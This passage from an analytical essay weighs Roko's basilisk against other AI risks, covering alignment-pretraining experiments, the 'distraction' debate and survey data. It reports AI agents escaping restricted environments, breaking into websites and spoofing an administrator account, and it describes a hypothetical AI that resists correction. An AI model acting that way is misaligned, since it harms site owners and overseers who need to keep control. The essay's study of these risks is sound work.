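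There was already some evidence that models can act on descriptions of this kind. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of imaginary chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answered in German. When later asked to respond as Pangolin, a model could answer in German without having seen any examples of Pangolin's replies. But this worked only when the training text repeated the description in many different wordings, so a few scattered mentions of an idea might have no effect.

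Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested Turner's hypothesis more directly in "Alignment Pretraining" (2026). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied the amount of training text about AI behaving well or badly. They then described situations in which an AI could take an acceptable or a harmful action, and measured how often each model chose the harmful one.

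Models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs made harmful choices more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect, reducing the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Both effects weakened but persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

These experiments concerned misaligned AI in general. Tice and colleagues did not isolate stories in which an AI punishes people for having failed to help it, so their results do not show that writing about Roko's basilisk makes models more vengeful. Any effect is likely to be small, because the basilisk accounts for a tiny part of what people have written about AI, and much of that part explains why an AI would not carry out the threat. But unlike the AI in most stories about hostile machines, the basilisk tortures people because it is good. A model might learn from this to associate benevolence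 with cruelty, which would be worse than learning that robots are dangerous. Researchers could test for an effect fairly simply by training matching models with the story, with the story and its refutations, and with neither, then comparing how the models treat people who once refused to help them.

If the results do apply to larger models, developers could train them on more examples of AIs that treat people decently. They would not have to ask people to stop telling the story, which LessWrong tried for five years without success.

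## How the scenario ranks, and whether it draws attention from other harms

Critics of Roko's basilisk often claim both that the scenario deserves almost no effort and that discussing it takes effort away from problems that deserve more. Either claim could be true without the other. People can discuss an imaginary threat without neglecting real ones, just as vampire films do not hold up cancer research, and a serious danger might deserve a great deal of work that still crowds out something else.

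### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt defined these as quantities that can be multiplied together. Scale is how much good it would do to solve 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra $1 million would increase those resources.

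Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and funders spend $50 million a year fighting it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 1,000 lives. Suppose also that 1% more money would solve 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million adds 2% to the budget, so it would save 1,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 200 lives. If the budget were $500 million, the same amount would save only 20. If more money couldn't help, it would save nobody, however many people the disease killed and however few were working on it.

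Roko's scenario does well on two of these measures. Torture lasting millions of years would be an enormous harm, and hardly anyone works on preventing it. (The formula actually breaks down here, because no percentage increase turns a budget of zero into $1 million, so one has to ask directly what the first million would buy.)

It is hard to think of anything useful to do about Roko's basilisk. No research programme or law aims to stop a future AI from punishing people who did not help create it, and the usual advice is to ignore the threat, which takes no money or effort. Donating to the AI's creation would not solve the problem, since it might help bring about the AI that punishes people. Studying the threat more closely would not obviously help either, since people are safe partly because they cannot model such an AI in detail.

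People could try to prevent anyone from building a cruel superintelligence through the ordinary work of keeping powerful AI under control and giving it decent aims, but there are much better reasons than the basilisk to do that work. The basilisk also doesn't help anyone decide which projects of this kind to fund. Research on threats between AI systems would be worth doing even if Roko had never posted anything.

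Someone who reasons like Pascal could still rank the scenario highly by multiplying its enormous scale by its tiny tractability. This argument has the same problem as Pascal's wager, in that nobody can tell whether a given action would make the punishment more or less likely.

Loss of control over AI, in which AI systems pursue aims that people do not want and cannot stop, is easier to work on than Roko's basilisk because researchers can study early signs of it and developers can try to prevent further incidents. Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents by early September in which AI agents had escaped their restricted software environments and taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. They created an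 account that seemed to belong to the site's administrator by replacing a Latin "e" in the name with a near-identical Cyrillic letter. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person.

Training experiments have also had measurable effects. Tice and colleagues, for example, made small models less harmful by adding documents about well-behaved AIs to their training data. Nobody knows whether such methods would work on a superintelligence, so the problem's tractability is uncertain but above zero.

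AI-assisted cyberattacks are already doing harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (CyberScoop, "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks", November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, "Double Trouble", November 2026). AI probably played a part in many of the new cases, but not all.

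The British agency said that these attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Governments and companies already spend heavily on security, so the field as a whole is not neglected, but parts of it may be. Infosecurity Magazine's "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (November 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of software flaws that AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4% had been fixed. An engineer who wrote more fixes could do some good the same day.

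| | Punishment by a future AI | Loss of control over AI | AI-assisted cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Enormous if it happened, but very unlikely | Possibly the death of everyone, at odds that some researchers put above 10% | Many breaches already, each with limited harm |
| **Tractability** | Nothing known to help except ignoring the threat | Uncertain, with some progress on existing models | High, since ordinary precautions stop most attacks |
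| **Neglectedness** | Almost total | Lower than ten years ago | Low overall, but fixes lag behind discoveries |

Whether the next dollar should go to preventing loss of control or to cybersecurity depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, so the comparison does not settle it. The basilisk comes last even for people who disagree about its probability, because none of them can name anything useful to spend the money on.

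### Why dismissing the basilisk does not dismiss extinction risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI could kill all humans, and put his personal estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) begins with Roko's basilisk and also quotes this post, so a reader could easily take the two ideas for the same kind of fantasy.

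They differ first in their probabilities. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million deaths on average, which is alarming without assuming 10⁵⁰ future lives or a million years of torture. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and estimates vary widely. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She may be right, but the weakness of Roko's argument is not evidence for her view.

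The two dangers would also come about in different ways. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to extinction. In one, people use AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens, or cause a disaster by accident. In the other, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival because its designers failed to specify what they really want, much as King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The AI protects itself and gathers resources, because both are useful for almost any goal, and it resists correction.

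This AI would kill everyone, including people who had donated to its creation. It would not need a grudge, an unusual decision theory or any interest in what people did before it existed. The best objections to Roko's argument, about pointless punishment and missing knowledge, are therefore no reason to think extinction is less likely.

Some answers work much better against the basilisk than against extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is simple: "don't build one". Roko came to the same conclusion about the AI he imagined. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will have important chances to prevent a disaster before a superintelligence exists, and mention the six-month pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. They doubt that people could cut off its resources or switch it off once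 it exists. Pinker's advice is hard to follow because many companies are trying to build very powerful AI, and each may expect the others to continue if it stops.

### The case against talk of existential risk

The most developed version of the distraction complaint is directed at a much broader set of beliefs than the basilisk. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticise, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are overlapping beliefs about how technology might transform humanity and fill the future with valuable lives. Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and descend, by way of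 transhumanism, from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. LessWrong is the main forum for the rationalism in the acronym.

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained to Gebru how these beliefs could make present harms look unimportant. By one estimate, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the part of the universe that humans might reach, while about 1.3 billion people now live in severe poverty. If every life counts equally and people today can affect the distant future, the poor are a negligible part of the total, and whether AGI turns out well matters far more than anything done to help them.

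Gebru thinks this suits billionaires and large companies very well, because the movement tells them to save humanity from a future catastrophe without asking them to stop exploiting people now. She mentioned Kenyan workers who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One of them said that after five months of the work, he had lost his family because of his mental state. She also recalled that when an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, about her concerns over language models, he said they were minuscule compared with his own.

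Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises a paper in which Gebru and Torres identify several harms from the pursuit of AGI. Companies build systems that are supposed to do anything, so nobody can design adequate tests for them. The systems use enormous resources, and the environmental damage falls mostly on marginalised people. Companies avoid blame by describing their products as if they were people. They also call themselves safety organisations while, in the paper's words, "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose. A page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, links to an essay by Ethan Zuckerman, who would like to hear more about whom AI systems include and exclude.

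The argument is a criticism of the whole project of building AGI and the extinction warnings that accompany it. It does not depend on the basilisk.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label “TESCREAL” is informative. The label covers both accelerationists, who want AGI as soon as possible, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop its development. Torres acknowledges this division but says that both groups imagine the same technological utopia and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. That is a large disagreement, however, because the two groups want opposite policies. A company can easily raise money by promising utopia, but it is harder to see how it benefits from people who want to shut it down. Gebru answers that the warnings and the promises often come from the same people. She points to Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling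 for a pause and then announced his own AI company.

Many others made this complaint in 2023, after ChatGPT and the pause letter brought talk of extinction into the news. In June, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an editorial in *Nature*, argued that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch called for a focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention. Meta was developing AI and had its own reasons to prefer that regulators not worry about where the technology might lead.

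These critics were writing about extinction risk in general, and the contrast they drew between present and future dangers was clearer then than it is now. When an AI agent breaks into a website during a test, the break-in is a present harm and also evidence about whether people will be able to control stronger systems later.

### Burneko on inevitability

Albert Burneko's essay for Defector is unusual because it criticises the basilisk directly. He addresses the popular version, and thinks its "basic trick" is to make people react to an imagined future as if it had already happened. This leaves out the possibility that people could decide together not to build the AI. He calls the thought experiment an enticement to "abandon the concept of human intention altogether".

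He sees the same trick in the warnings from Anthropic's staff. He argues that if they believed their work might kill everyone, they would beg humanity to stop it, but nearly all of them go back to work. In his view, they want people to stop asking whether to build such an AI and ask only how.

Burneko is right that the popular version depends on inevitability, and his objection is close to Roko's own conclusion. It is also awkward for researchers who think AI may kill everyone but help to build it anyway. They usually argue that others would build it less carefully, which assumes that the technology is more or less inevitable.

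But Burneko exaggerates when he says that the worried people inside the industry overwhelmingly do not want AI slowed down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. On the same day as Burneko's essay, Moody published his article about researchers calling for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, one of the two Anthropic researchers Burneko quotes, had resigned, as the essay acknowledges. Burneko also calls the extinction claims laughable when applied to today's AI products, but Hubinger's estimate was about the next ten years.

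### What strange ideas cost

Some people who work on AI safety also object that the basilisk makes them look ridiculous. In 2014 Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, argued on LessWrong that everyone has a limited supply of "weirdness points". An audience will put up with a few strange opinions from someone it otherwise trusts, but each one uses up some of that trust, so advocates should save it for the opinions that matter most. Hurford thought, for instance, that someone who wanted to help poor Americans could support better tax credits and looser zoning laws, even if a universal basic income might help more. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander had similarly proposed that group members earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by being competent and conforming, and can then use it up by departing from the group's norms.

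The basilisk is a very poor way to spend this credit, because it is extremely strange and accepting it leads to nothing useful. It is also easy to find people put off by similar ideas. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public, quotes a 2023 Washington Post piece that described extinction risk as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Gebru told Truthdig's audience that more than ten years earlier, someone had told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made it the most important problem to work on. She thought this was ridiculous, and she later became one of the movement's best-known critics. Burneko goes from the basilisk to dismissing Hubinger's estimate within a few paragraphs. They all had other reasons for their opinions, though, and nobody has measured how much the basilisk itself has damaged the field's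 reputation.

Others reply that strange ideas attract open-minded people. LessWrong drew readers who were willing to follow an unusual argument, and some of them went to work on AI safety when few others would. Torres recalls that it was once hard to get Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, to take superintelligence seriously. Both now warn about it publicly. If the people worried about AI had avoided every subject that sounded strange in 2010, they would have avoided superintelligence too.

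This is a good defence of discussing superintelligence, but a weaker one of discussing the basilisk. A forum known for strange ideas will attract credulous people as well as open-minded ones, and AI safety does not need recruits who came because they feared torture. Keeping quiet about the basilisk now would not protect researchers' credibility much, though, because most of its publicity has come from journalists and critics, and LessWrong's attempt to prevent discussion only gave them more to write about.

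### Whether the distraction argument holds up

Critics have often claimed, without showing it, that talk of extinction from AI distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from dealing with the harms AI does today.

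Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, but usually by playing down the risks of their products. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also point out that deliberately frightening the public would be risky for a company, since voters might demand more regulation.

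They acknowledge that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but might do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so critics may suspect him of partiality. The political evidence is also dated. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that September Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These events show that politicians' priorities can change within a year or two, but not that extinction had distracted anyone. Newsom's deepfake laws show that legislators did not ignore present harms, but perhaps they would have passed more such laws if nobody had been talking about extinction, and newer examples could not rule that out.

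The clearest trade-off was at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered dangers to democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally choose global problems, just as climate summits give warming priority over habitat loss. This may justify the organisers' choice, but conference time is limited, so the focus on extinction still left less time for other subjects.

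In at least one case, though, charitable funding for work on present AI harms increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, after months of headlines about AI causing human extinction, it granted the group another $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. One funder's grants cannot represent a whole field, and foundations often take months to decide, but this funder's support did not suddenly collapse.

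### The survey experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis on the public. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

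Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

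If stories about extinction distract people from immediate harms, the group that read them should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how much the stories changed the average ratings. The adjusted *P* is the probability of getting a change at least that large if the stories had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
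|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
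| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction stories made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious, and in the first experiment they also made AI seem more capable of causing those harms. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

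One result does look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A calculation from that experiment's published figures gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks too large, but a small distracting effect remains possible. The paper's title says that these narratives do not distract, while the text reports only that there is no "consistent evidence" that they do.

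Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give high marks to both extinction and bias. Legislators with limited time and foundations with limited money have to choose between them. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read five headlines, but the critics are worried about years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

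Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, give another reason to doubt that extinction stories draw much public attention away from nearer harms. They argue that these stories have not produced lasting public pressure on governments, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see themselves in the story. Their tests of campaign messages suggest that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

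### Legislators, funders and the basilisk itself

The question is more open for institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, concludes that the Zurich experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The review contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. They could both be right, because voters may continue to care about biased software while the officials who might regulate it spend their time on something else.

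To settle this, researchers would have to follow hearings, staff and budgets over several years and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction. People who disagreed about the danger would still interpret the results differently. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes the chain of reasoning from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and lethal misalignment. If he is right, governments should not spend money on preventing extinction, even if the money would not otherwise have gone to fighting bias. But a regulator who takes some time from other harms to work on extinction has not been distracted if Hubinger is right.

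Nobody has tested the basilisk in this way. The Zurich experiments used news about existential risks in general, and Roko's story might affect people differently. It is about what will happen to the reader personally, a quality that Trippenbach and colleagues found missing from most stories about extinction. It also describes an AI with a mind and a motive, and the 2026 review suggests that treating AI as human may make speculative dangers more vivid.

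The basilisk diverts very little from work on other harms. It has no budget, staff or place on any legislative agenda, so it mainly takes up the time of people who read and write about it. If a million people each spent ten minutes on an article about the basilisk, the total would be about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work. But most of those readers would otherwise have read something else for entertainment. If 1% of the time would have gone to useful work on AI, the loss is less than one working year. These figures are invented, but they would have to be far too low for the basilisk to matter much to the fight against cybercrime or biased software.

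The basilisk may distract people more from extinction risk than from present harms. A journalist who wants to show that fears about AI are absurd can begin with Roko's torturing machine, and readers may never hear the better arguments for those fears. This is also a guess, but an experiment could test it. Researchers could show one group an account of the basilisk, another an ordinary account of extinction risk, and a third an unrelated story, then give everyone $10 to divide among charities that work on extinction risk, present harms from AI, and causes unrelated to AI. With a fixed sum, unlike with separate ratings, people could give more to one cause only by giving less to another.
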